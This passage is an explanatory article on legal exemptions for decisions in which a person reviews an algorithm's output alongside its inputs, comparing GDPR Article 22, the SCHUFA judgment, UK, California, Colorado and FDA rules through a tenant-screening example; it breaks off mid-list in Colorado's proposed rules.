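# Human-in-the-loop exemptions: decisions in which a person sees an algorithm's output with its inputs and can overrule it

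## What the exemption is, and the other ways to put a person in a decision

Landlords, employers, lenders and public agencies use software to help decide who gets a flat, a job, a loan or a benefit. Lawmakers often call this software automated decision-making technology, or ADMT. It processes data about a person and produces a score, a ranking, a recommendation or a decision, though statutes differ on the definition. Laws on ADMT give the people these decisions affect some protection, such as notice that an organisation used a tool, or a way to correct wrong data and contest the result.

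Many of these laws stop applying, or apply more lightly, when a person takes part in the decision. Such a rule is called a human-involvement exemption. The best-known one is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016. Its *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The word "solely" creates the exemption. California's privacy regulations have a similar effect because they define automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. An article in the National Law Review calls the resulting gap the "human involvement" exception. The wording varies widely elsewhere, and *Co-opting or Centering the Human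 Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) lists American bills that require anything from "oversight" to "affirmative review".

In a side-by-side decision, a person sees a tool's output and its inputs (the information about the case that the tool used) and may ignore the output. The exemption is hardest to judge in these decisions. Whether the person is deciding or mostly approving depends on details that the phrase "human in the loop" leaves out.

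### One rental application, five arrangements

Tenant screening is a good running example because landlords' practices cover most of the ways to put a person in a decision. American screening companies combine credit reports, criminal records, housing-court records and sometimes rental history (Wu, Nelson and Kuehnhoff, *Digital Denials*, 2023). Many also sell a score or a recommendation to accept or reject the applicant. In a survey of about 400 Californian landlords, almost two-thirds had received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation (TechEquity, *Screened out of housing*, 2024).

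Suppose, then, that a letting agent has an application for a two-bedroom flat. The screening tool scores applicants out of 100, the landlord's cutoff is 60, and this applicant gets 52. The file behind the score holds a short credit history and an eviction case from four years ago, which the landlord of the time filed and then dropped. The applicant also has letters from two previous landlords confirming years of rent paid on time. The tool has never processed the letters. The landlord could organise the decision in at least five ways:

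1. The score decides alone. Software rejects everyone below 60, and the agent finds out afterwards, if at all.
2. The agent sees only the score. The screen shows 52, perhaps with a red light, and the agent decides.
3. The agent sees the score and the file together, and may ignore the score. This is the side-by-side decision.
4. The agent reads the file and records a view, then sees the 52 and may revise. This is a human-first decision.
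5. The score decides, and someone examines the rejection later. This is after-the-fact review, and it may cover every case, a sample, or only the cases in which an applicant asks.

These distinctions are less clear in practice. A property manager in a Massachusetts lawsuit, quoted by Wu and colleagues, said that the screening company sent a number, and that applicants above the approved number went forward while those below it got a letter. A Texas lawyer told Wu and colleagues about software that showed staff only a green "go" or a red "stop". A person is involved in both processes, but it is hard to say what the person adds. The housing magazine Shelterforce (2025) reports that screening tools sometimes pass on the underlying information, but many give only a score or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

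Nobody seems to have a good count of how often landlords review the data behind a score or recommendation. When Wu and colleagues asked lawyers, advocates and counsellors who help renters, 46% of the 156 who answered said that private landlords rarely or never did. These respondents mostly meet renters after something has gone wrong, so the figure probably overstates the problem. One respondent in Minnesota said that most landlords there worked from the data.

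### Seeing the file, being able to overrule, and being equipped to

A person in the loop may see the inputs, have the authority to overrule the tool, or have the time and knowledge to use that authority well. Often a person has only some of these, although people talk about them as if they came together.

*CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), from the United States Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, shows how an organisation can separate an algorithm's output from its inputs. In 2016 a tenant in Connecticut asked to move to a larger flat so that her son, who had suffered a serious brain injury, could live with her. The property company, WinnResidential, ran the son's name through a criminal-records tool. Head office could open the full record, but the on-site manager saw only "Record(s) Found" and told the tenant that the application had failed. The record was a pending shoplifting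 charge, which the tenant later got dropped. By default the tool showed the full data to every user. WinnResidential had switched that off for on-site staff because its executives worried that leasing commissions would sway them, which is a plausible concern.

The court held that the landlord, and not the screening company, had caused the denial, since the landlord chose the search criteria, the settings and the outcome. (The tool filters records by criteria that the landlord sets and does not predict anything, so the ruling is a weaker guide to predictive scores.)

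*Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (Bedayn, 2024), an Associated Press report, describes a case in which the authority to overrule was missing. Mary Louis, a Massachusetts renter with a housing voucher, was refused a flat in 2021 after a low score from SafeRent, the same screening company under a newer name. Louis appealed and sent references from two landlords. The management company answered that it took no appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". SafeRent, however, argued in court that it should not be liable because landlords made the final decision. It settled without admitting fault.

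Time and knowledge are easier to overlook because a flow chart does not show them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) describes the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The safety driver had full authority to brake but had been looking down, and the car's first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, roughly the limit of human reaction. An agent with a stack of applications has more time, but may still not have enough to read each file, or may not know that a landlord can file an eviction case and lose it. Even a landlord who reads the report may apply a fixed rule to it. In an experiment with simulated screening reports, *Which Information Matters* (So, 2023) found that landlords used blanket screening policies.

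California's test for human involvement has three separate requirements, according to the National Law Review. The person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. None of these requirements is about time.

### Inputs and outside evidence

In the rental example, the credit history and the eviction case are inputs. The landlords' letters are outside evidence, which is relevant information that the person has and the tool did not use. Inputs and outside evidence let the agent catch different mistakes.

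An agent who sees the inputs can notice when the tool has misread them. Wu and colleagues give the examples of an algorithm that treats an arrest as a conviction, or a ten-year-old crime as a five-year-old one. The agent can also weigh the same facts differently, for instance by giving a dropped eviction case no weight. But the agent cannot tell from the file what is missing from it. If the screening company has attached another person's eviction record, an agent who reads the file may repeat the tool's error, unless a detail such as a mismatched birth date reveals the mistake.

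Tenant screening reports and scores overwhelmingly leave out how applicants have paid rent before, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* (2022). By industry estimates, the consumer reporting system covers rent payments for between 1.7% and 2.3% of American renters. Louis's references covered 16 years of rent paid early or on time. The score also did not account for the voucher, and public housing authorities pay over 73% of a voucher holder's rent on average, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the renters. A landlord who wanted to predict missed rent would want to know about both the payment history and the voucher.

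A rule that only requires the agent to see the tool's inputs does not guarantee that the agent has any information beyond those inputs. Outside evidence also tends to arrive late, because applicants can hardly rebut a score before they hear of it. Louis, for example, sent the references after the rejection.

### How a score can pull on a judgment

Automation bias, a psychological term that comes up throughout the debate over the exemption, is the tendency to follow a tool's output when other available information shows it is wrong. An agent who rejects an applicant because the screen shows 52, despite seeing that the former landlord dropped the eviction case, may be showing automation bias. Merely agreeing with the tool is not automation bias, since the tool may be right.

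Anchoring is the tendency of a person's judgments to shift toward a number they have seen. It does not require trust in machines, since a colleague's guess could have the same effect. An anchored agent may read the whole file carefully and still, without noticing, settle on a figure closer to 52 than they would have if they hadn't seen that number. The human-first decision is mainly meant to counter this by recording the agent's view before the number appears. It takes experiments to find out how strong either effect is in practice.

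### How much the person can change

Chiodo and colleagues sort these arrangements more formally, by how much the human can change. They use the oracle machine, a model from computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question, and continue with the answer. Here the program is the tool with its surrounding workflow, and the oracle is the human, whose answers the designer cannot predict.

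Only some questions count. A "real query" is a point at which the computation forks and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. If every answer leaves the same outcomes open, asking was a formality. Counting real queries gives three kinds of setup:

- In trivial monitoring there are none. The human can halt the process but cannot otherwise alter the result, so the machine computes the same function whoever is watching.
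- In an endpoint action there is exactly one, at the end, and the human's answer is the output. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- In an involved interaction there is more than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

Their example is a route planner. A driver who can only accept or refuse a single proposed route is monitoring. A driver who chooses among several routes is taking an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the planner prompts the driver for an arrival time, does some computation, prompts for who else is coming, and might eventually suggest taking the train instead of driving.

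The scheme makes fewer distinctions than the list of five when applied to the letting agent. If the agent's answer settles the matter, then seeing only the score, seeing the score with the file, and recording a view first are all endpoint actions. The agent's early view in a human-first decision never enters the tool's calculation, so it adds no real query. After-the-fact review is also an endpoint action in the cases that someone reviews, provided the reviewer can turn a rejection into an acceptance. The scheme measures power over the result but not whether the agent has the file, which is a fair reason to treat authority and information separately.

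A setup can also change category through use. SCHUFA, a German company, sold credit scores to banks, which formally made the loan decisions. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the scoring itself as an automated decision because the banks relied on it so heavily. Chiodo and colleagues read this as an endpoint action that had reverted to trivial monitoring. If a bank accepts everyone above a threshold and rejects everyone below it, a line of code could do the same job. They concede that the kinds are hard to tell apart in practice.

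They would prefer the law to push organisations towards involved interaction, which none of the five arrangements uses. A screening tool of that sort might prompt the agent to enter how the eviction case ended, or what could stand in for a short credit history, and the landlords' letters could then influence the decision. But after a bad decision, nobody could easily tell whose contribution caused it.

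### The person as exemption and as safeguard

A law can exempt a decision because a person takes part in it, or it can cover the decision and require human involvement as a safeguard. Article 22 of the GDPR does both. It covers only solely automated decisions, and where it allows them, Chiodo and colleagues note, the organisation must let people request human intervention. Colorado's 2026 law on ADMT uses human involvement as a safeguard after a decision has gone against someone. The General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, describes a right to request "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

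The qualifications can look almost the same in both roles. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists what Colorado expects of a reviewer: authority to override the decision, training, primary evidence, access to information about the system's inputs, and no defaulting to the output. California requires much of the same before it exempts a business from its rules. If a Colorado reviewer approves a rejection without properly checking it, the applicant still has the law's other protections, such as the right to correct wrong data. But if a business wrongly claims an exemption on the basis of such a review, the applicant may get no protection under that law and may never learn that a tool was involved. An organisation that can get an exemption by having a person present also has little reason to spend more on that person than the test requires. Khan describes bills under which any human review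 of, say, a healthcare document removes the duty to disclose the use of AI, and warns that "even a cursory review can become an escape clause".

Whether a side-by-side decision should be exempt is a separate question from whether an agent who sees the score and the file together oversees the tool better than a reviewer who examines its decisions afterwards. Even if the agent is the better check on the tool, a legislature could reasonably refuse the exemption, because an attentive agent is no substitute for telling applicants what information the file contains about them.

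## Laws that exempt a decision because a person took part

None of the main human-involvement exemptions applies merely because a person saw the output with its inputs and could ignore it. An American rule for medical software comes closest, and Colorado's privacy rules come nearly as close. The other tests also depend on what the person did with the information, and sometimes on what the person knew. The exemptions also differ in what the affected person loses, which ranges from a single right to opt out to nearly everything the rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) provide.

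### What "solely" means in the GDPR

An organisation may make a solely automated decision covered by Article 22 of the GDPR on only three grounds: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The organisation must also give meaningful information about the logic involved, and the person can normally ask for human intervention and contest the result. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention.

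When a person takes part in the decision, Article 22's extra duties do not apply, but the rest of the GDPR does. If a German landlord's agent decided to reject an applicant, the landlord would still have to keep the applicant's data accurate and provide a copy on request. The applicant would not have a right under Article 22 to contest the rejection.

Article 22 does not specify how much the person has to do. The usual test comes from guidelines finalised in 2018 by the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's national data protection regulators. The regulators warned organisations against fabricating human involvement to avoid Article 22. If staff routinely apply a software-generated profile and have no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. A person's oversight counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision,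 and the regulators expect them to consider all the relevant data.

The letting agent in the rental example sees a score of 52 next to the applicant's file and is free to ignore it. The agent may still lack the authority to accept the applicant, because head office might have to approve anyone who scores below 60. The agent may also lack competence, and might misread the right document even with it on the screen.

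"All the relevant data" also covers more than the tool's inputs. Letters from an applicant's previous landlords are relevant, so an agent who had them but didn't read them would not meet this requirement, even after studying the credit history carefully. The agent must also actually influence the decision, and being allowed to overrule the score is not enough. An agent who never overrules it will have trouble showing any influence, even after reading every file. The regulators ask organisations to record in their impact assessments how far a person takes part and at what stage, which would at least leave some evidence.

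### When the score is already the decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, makes the exemption harder to claim where one company produces the score and another acts on it. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection regulator in the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she went to court.

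The CJEU broke Article 22 into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. SCHUFA's score met the second condition because software produced it. The lender's conduct mattered only for the third. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan to applicants with a low score, and the CJEU concluded that a score with such "a determining role" significantly affects the applicant. SCHUFA was therefore making an automated decision itself whenever it calculated such a score.

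On this reasoning, a loan officer can make the score less decisive but not less automated. Showing officers the applicant's file alongside the score would help only if they then departed from low scores reasonably often.

The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it would not have made a decision. The lender might have to explain it but generally would not have the information. Tenant screening has the same structure, because the screening company knows how the score works but the landlord turns the applicant down. But the court tied this part of its argument to situations with three parties. A landlord who built its own scoring tool would know how the score works and also make the decision, and the regulators' test of meaningful involvement is probably the better guide in that case.

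The judgment does not set a threshold. "Almost all cases" was the German court's description, and as Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, pointed out, the CJEU relied on it to settle whether a score could be a decision. Lenders who checked every file and found the scores accurate would also refuse as often as lenders who checked nothing, so a high refusal rate does not show why lenders refused. An agent in a side-by-side decision could therefore do everything the regulators ask, agree with the tool nearly every time, and still leave the screening company subject to Article 22.

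### What the EU's digital omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a statement that organisations may make such decisions under listed conditions. It would also have made the contract ground easier to use by clarifying that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

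EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU read the article's current "right" as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, and new wording could undo that reading.

The member states were less keen on the first change. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) text of 21 May, restored the "right not to be subject" to these decisions but kept the clarification about contracts. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported that on 21 October the member states' ambassadors agreed on a negotiating position. Negotiations cannot begin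 until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by 25 October. By then its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. For now, the original Article 22 applies.

Both the Commission's proposal and the May draft kept the word "solely", so side-by-side decisions would face the same test as today. The change to the contract ground could matter more in practice, because a landlord who can lawfully let software decide has less reason to involve an agent in each decision. The landlord would then have to offer human intervention to applicants who ask for it.

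### The United Kingdom since February 2026

Britain loosened its rules on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. An organisation can now usually let software alone make a significant decision, provided it informs the people affected and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

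The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the organisation reached the decision by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A tenant score is clearly profiling. The more the agent's rejection depends on the score of 52, the harder it is to call the agent's part meaningful. But the Act does not require the agent to see the inputs, and it sets no minimum for time or training.

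The law leaves the details to the regulator, the ICO, which opened a consultation on its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, an employer must ensure that a human can influence the decision before it takes effect and has authority to change the outcome. The involvement must also be active and genuine. A side-by-side decision meets the timing requirement, and it meets the authority requirement if the agent can really accept the applicant, but it does not guarantee active involvement. Review after the decision takes effect comes too late, so a landlord who reviews rejections a week later has provided a safeguard but does not qualify for an exemption.

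The draft might also cover some scores before an agent sees them. Wiggin's *Automated decision making* notes that the ICO proposes a broad meaning for "decision", which could lead to results like those in the SCHUFA case. British courts may take account of that judgment but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU gave it after the UK had left the EU.

These rules are not settled. On 13 November, the ICO's online advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The impact assessment accompanying the draft (ICO, 2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Article 22D also lets ministers specify by regulation cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. A British government could therefore exempt side-by-side decisions, or refuse to, without passing another Act.

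Under the EU's rules, involving a person can make an otherwise forbidden decision lawful. Since the reform, the decision is usually lawful in Britain anyway, and involving a person exempts the organisation from providing the safeguards. The ICO, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, calls the new system "a right of challenge with safeguards". An applicant has that right when software alone rejects them, but not when an agent was meaningfully involved in the rejection.

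### California's move from "facilitate" to "replace"

California's privacy regulations are more specific about what counts as human involvement. Under rule 7001(e), a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses a tool's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

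Earlier drafts covered much more. The draft that the California Privacy Protection Agency released for comment in November 2024 also applied to technology that "substantially facilitates" human decision-making, meaning that a person uses the output as a key factor. One of its examples was a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision. Many side-by-side decisions fit that description, and a landlord could not have avoided the rules by giving the agent the file. In May 2025 the agency changed "facilitate" to "replace", and the narrower version became law.

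The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, part of the final statement of reasons for the regulations, records the arguments over the change. Businesses and their representatives mostly supported it, though some wanted the rules to cover only fully automated systems. Critics thought minimal human involvement would now exempt a company from the rules. They pointed to automation bias and asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources as well as authority. They also wanted the tool's developer to give reviewers a thorough description of its logic.

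The agency added none of this. It replied that the duty to analyse the output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources", so it reads the rule as including a requirement about time. It also called its test a performance-based standard and said that businesses cannot "self-certify out of coverage". These replies are good evidence of how the agency means to apply the rule, but the word "time" is not in the rule, and a court might give the replies less weight than the text.

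Some businesses argued that the duty to analyse "relevant" information was too vague and too broad, and proposed "necessary" instead. Others suggested that a business should comply if its reviewer was equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, without having to review each one. The agency rejected both proposals, though it conceded that a reviewer need not examine "all" information. Under the second proposal, giving a trained agent a side-by-side screen might have been enough, but the adopted rule requires the agent to look at the case.

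Suppose the agent knows what a 52 means, reads the file and can accept the applicant. The agent probably satisfies the rule if the file contains all the relevant information the agent has. This is less certain if the two landlords' letters are also on the desk and the agent ignores them. The letters are plainly relevant to whether the applicant will pay the rent, so ignoring them looks like a failure to analyse "other information". But the agency has conceded that reviewers need not read everything, which leaves a landlord some room to argue otherwise. The rule does not seem to require anyone to look for such letters.

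If a business passes the test, its use of the tool is exempt from the ADMT rules. Otherwise, the rules would require the business to assess the risks, notify people before using the tool, let them opt out and give them access to information about the decision. Those rights matter most to someone who does not know that a score exists, and California provides no reduced version of them for assisted decisions.

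Businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, so the test has no enforcement record yet. It may never apply to many tenants, because California's privacy statute largely exempts uses of consumer reports that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act already regulates. Colorado's privacy statute has a similar exemption, so for tenant screening both states' tests are mostly useful as models for writing rules.

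### Colorado's three tiers

Most exemptions force every decision into one of two boxes. The rules under the Colorado Privacy Act, which took effect in 2023, have three:

- Solely automated processing has no human review, oversight, involvement or intervention.
- In human-reviewed automated processing, a person reviews the processing but does not engage with it enough to reach the next tier. Looking at the output without meaningful consideration belongs here.
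- In human-involved automated processing, a person meaningfully considers the available data used in the processing or any output of it, and has authority to change or influence the outcome.

A consumer may opt out of profiling that feeds into a significant decision, such as one about housing, lending or a job. The business must honour the request in the first two tiers. It may refuse in the third, but must then tell the consumer which decision is at issue, what categories of data are used, the logic of the profiling in plain language, the role of the person involved in the decision, and how to correct or delete the data.

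Colorado's middle tier is useful because it names decisions in which an agent opens the file, glances at the 52 and clicks "reject", and treats them like decisions made by software alone. The GDPR's regulators reach a similar result by calling such involvement a token gesture, but they have to argue that a decision involving a person was "solely" automated, which Colorado's separate category makes unnecessary.

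The definition of the top tier nearly describes a side-by-side decision. The rule requires meaningful consideration of the data *or* the output, so an agent who sees both has more than it requires. An agent who saw only the score, but thought hard about it, could qualify. The authority requirement is also easy to meet. California's reviewer must be able to make or change the decision, while Colorado's need only be able to influence the outcome, so a junior agent whose recommendation goes to head office might count in Colorado.

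Seeing the file does not prove meaningful consideration, and Colorado's definition gives little help in recognising it. The definition does not mention training or knowledge of how the tool works. It also does not require outside evidence, because the data to be considered are those "used in the processing", so an agent could leave the landlords' letters unopened and still reach the top tier.

Colorado can perhaps afford a loose definition because the exemption removes so little. The consumer loses the ability to insist on an opt-out but still gets an explanation after asking for one. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules*, profiling in all three tiers can also trigger a data protection assessment, in which the business documents the risks before it starts. An agent's involvement does not release the business from that work. (Colorado's separate 2026 law on ADMT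 uses a different test and can cover decisions that a person makes with a tool's help.)

### Clinical decision support software

The closest match to an exemption for side-by-side decisions is in American medical law. Software that helps diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates and may have to review before sale. In 2016 Congress excluded from this category some software that supports clinicians' decisions, such as a program that reads a patient's symptoms and history and suggests a drug for the doctor to consider.

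The law firm Covington sets out the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic device or similar source.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, about a patient or more generally.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a healthcare professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
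4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about a patient.

The fourth criterion is close to the idea that a decision should be exempt because a person saw the tool's inputs and could disagree with its output. But "the basis" of a recommendation includes more than the inputs. A doctor who sees a patient's blood pressure, age and test results next to a recommendation may not know why the software recommended one drug over another. In guidance from 2022, the FDA recommended that developers also describe the underlying logic in plain language, explain how they had tested the software, and flag missing or unusual patient data. The 2026 version keeps the recommendations on what to provide, according to Covington, and puts more weight on whether clinicians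 can use the information. The FDA wants developers to put the details that matter for the decision first and to avoid overload, so a screen that shows every input next to the recommendation would do badly by that standard.

The FDA also wants recommendations to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed literature. Covington notes that the agency does not address tools built on proprietary algorithms or new kinds of data. A commercial tenant score, or a SCHUFA score with secret weights, would probably fail a version of the fourth criterion written for housing or credit. A landlord's agent could inspect an applicant's file without learning how the company had calculated the tenant score from it.

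In another respect the medical test is the easiest of the five to meet. The other four depend on what people do in a decision or decision process, while the FDA exemption depends on what a product's maker intends it to let professionals do. Software that enables independent review stays outside device regulation even if a doctor accepts every suggestion without reading further. California, by contrast, requires an actual review.

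An opportunity to review software's output is more useful in a clinic than in a letting office. The user must be a healthcare professional, which serves the same purpose as the competence requirement in the GDPR guidelines. Doctors can often question or examine the patient, so they tend to have evidence that the software lacks. They also answer to licensing boards and can be sued for malpractice. The exclusion of images and signals removes many tools whose inputs are hard to check by reading. A legislature that borrowed only the fourth criterion would omit these other protections.

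#### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued revised guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026. Two of the changes concern when a clinician is likely to defer to software. In 2022 the agency linked automation bias to software that gives a single specific answer instead of a list of options, and to situations that call for urgent action. It used both points to interpret the third criterion narrowly, and critics replied that the statute mentioned neither.

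The FDA has softened its position on software that gives a single recommendation. Its 2022 reading of the statute generally required software to offer a list of options, which made little sense when only one was medically appropriate. The agency has not changed that reading, but it will now exercise enforcement discretion in such cases, meaning it does not intend to apply the device rules if the software meets the other criteria. It has not explained how a developer should establish that only one recommendation is appropriate, which may be the judgment a clinician ought to check.

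The FDA moved its restriction on time-critical use from the third criterion to the fourth. Under the fourth, such use counts against software because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation independently. The restriction fits better there because it makes time part of the definition of independent review, which none of the other four tests does in its text. The agency still has not specified when a decision becomes time-critical. An emergency department presumably qualifies, but a clinic with seven minutes per patient might not, even though the doctor there may have just as little chance to check.

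Covington adds that the guidance does not discuss AI specifically, even though the FDA presented it as part of its work on AI. It is therefore unclear how a chatbot for doctors could meet the fourth criterion when its developer cannot fully explain how the chatbot arrived at an answer.

### The five tests compared

The table takes the agent or clinician to have the tool's output and inputs on one screen and permission to ignore the output.

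| Test | What it requires beyond that | Is a side-by-side decision enough? | What the affected person loses if the exemption applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Actual influence on the result, authority and competence to change it, and consideration of all relevant data. Under the SCHUFA judgment, an outside company's score must also not play a determining role. | No, though it helps. | The limits on solely automated decisions, and the linked rights to an explanation, human intervention and contest. Other GDPR rights remain. |
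| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Meaningful involvement before the decision takes effect, judged partly by how far profiling produced it. The ICO's guidance is still a draft. | Not by itself. Ministers could change this by regulations. | Notice of the automated decision, and the rights to comment, obtain human intervention and contest. |
| California rule 7001(e) | Knowledge of how to interpret the output, analysis of it and other relevant information, and authority to make or change the decision. | Only if the reviewer knows the tool and does the analysis. | The notice, opt-out and access rights in the ADMT rules. The business also avoids the risk assessment tied to ADMT. |
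| Colorado Privacy Act rules | Meaningful consideration of the data or the output, and authority to change or influence the outcome. | Nearly. Only meaningful consideration is missing. | The power to insist on an opt-out. The business must still explain a refusal, and may still need an assessment. |
| FDA exemption for clinical decision support | Software intended to let a professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, with no analysis of images or signals and no time-critical use. | Often, if the screen also explains the basis. Actual review is not a condition. | FDA oversight of the software as a medical device. |

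## Laws that cover assisted decisions, and Colorado's two tests

A law on automated decisions can also apply because a tool's score or recommendation influenced the outcome, whoever made the decision. An organisation cannot escape such a law simply by adding a person. Colorado chose this design in 2026. The European Union's AI Act, a Canadian government directive and a new Australian privacy duty also cover some decisions that people make with a tool's help. But someone still has to work out how much the tool influenced a person who also had other information, and Colorado has spent much of 2026 on that question.

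### What Colorado's 2026 Act covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May, replaces a 2024 act on AI that never took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the legislature dropped the earlier act's mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. The new Act mostly imposes duties to inform people, and it covers decisions made from 1 January 2027.

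The Act defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data to produce output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. That definition alone would include much ordinary office software, but two conditions narrow it. The decision must be consequential, meaning it concerns a home, a job, education, lending, insurance, health care or an essential public service. The tool must also "materially influence" the decision, which means its output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (one that is more than negligible) and must affect the outcome. Scoring, ranking and recommending count as affecting the outcome, as does anything else that meaningfully alters how someone decides. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

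The Act can apply no matter who makes the final decision. If the letting agent rejects an applicant partly because of a score of 52, it applies even if the agent thought about it for an hour. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, called this a "significantly lower threshold" than California's, under which a tool must replace human decision-making or come close to it. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that Colorado's Act also applies to small firms and nonprofits, while California's rules reach only businesses with large revenues or a lot of personal data. Colorado's Act names residential leases and, unlike the state's privacy statute, has no general exemption for consumer reports, so a landlord with a dozen flats could be covered.

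The legislature excluded some tools by name, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. It also excluded tools that people use only to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. The Act therefore covers a program that adds the 52, but not one that only lays out the applicant's file.

This boundary is harder to apply to a language model that summarises the file. If the summary mentions an eviction case from four years ago, it is only presenting information. If it describes the applicant as a payment risk, it contains an inference, because the state's proposed rules count any opinion or characterisation as one. But a summary that doesn't mention that the landlord dropped the eviction case might do the applicant as much damage, and it would probably be excluded because it expresses no opinion.

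A general-purpose chatbot is excluded if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for use in consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits that use. An agent who pastes an applicant's file into a chatbot and asks whether to accept the applicant arguably breaks the first condition, because the agent intends that use.

The Act also exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees. Some clinical decision support software is not regulated by the FDA because a doctor can review the basis for its recommendations, so it cannot use this exemption. This probably makes little difference, because the Act separately exempts most healthcare providers except when they act as employers.

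### What a landlord owes the applicant

A landlord must give notice before using a covered tool, but a prominent public notice or a link near the application form is enough. If the decision goes against the applicant, the landlord has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The landlord must also explain how the applicant can find out which tool was used, who developed it, what kinds of personal data it used, and where the data came from.

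The applicant can then have wrong facts corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant can also ask for a human review, where that is commercially reasonable. An applicant whose file contains another person's eviction record can have it removed, but one who thinks a score of 52 is unfair, even though the facts behind it are accurate, can only ask for the review.

California's rules give people more protection in each case they cover. Zweifel-Keegan notes that businesses there must generally offer either an opt-out from the tool or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, and that the notice before use must describe how the tool works. Colorado's Act requires less but covers many more decisions. That seems a sensible trade if the main worry is that applicants never learn a score exists, since a notice is a small burden even when the agent was careful.

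Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and applicants get no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally allow 60 days to correct a fixable violation, unless it was knowing or repeated.

A separate part of the Act covers discrimination claims under existing state law. Courts must decide how much of the fault lies with a tool's developer and how much with the organisation that used it, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. A screening company could not avoid liability simply by arguing, as SafeRent did in Massachusetts, that the landlord made the final decision. It would be liable to the extent that its tool materially influenced the decision and the landlord used the tool as intended.

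### Two standards for a factor too small to count

The Act allows the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" through presumptions, examples and objective indicators. On 11 August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible standards and invited the public to comment on which to adopt. Fisher Phillips (2026), an employment law firm, wrote that the choice would determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools were regulated.

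Both standards contain the same presumption, which puts the burden of proof on the organisation. The attorney general may assume that a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output materially influenced a decision if three things are true:

- The output is about the person whom the decision concerns.
- The decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or it filtered the information that the decision-maker saw.
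- The decision is consistent with it.

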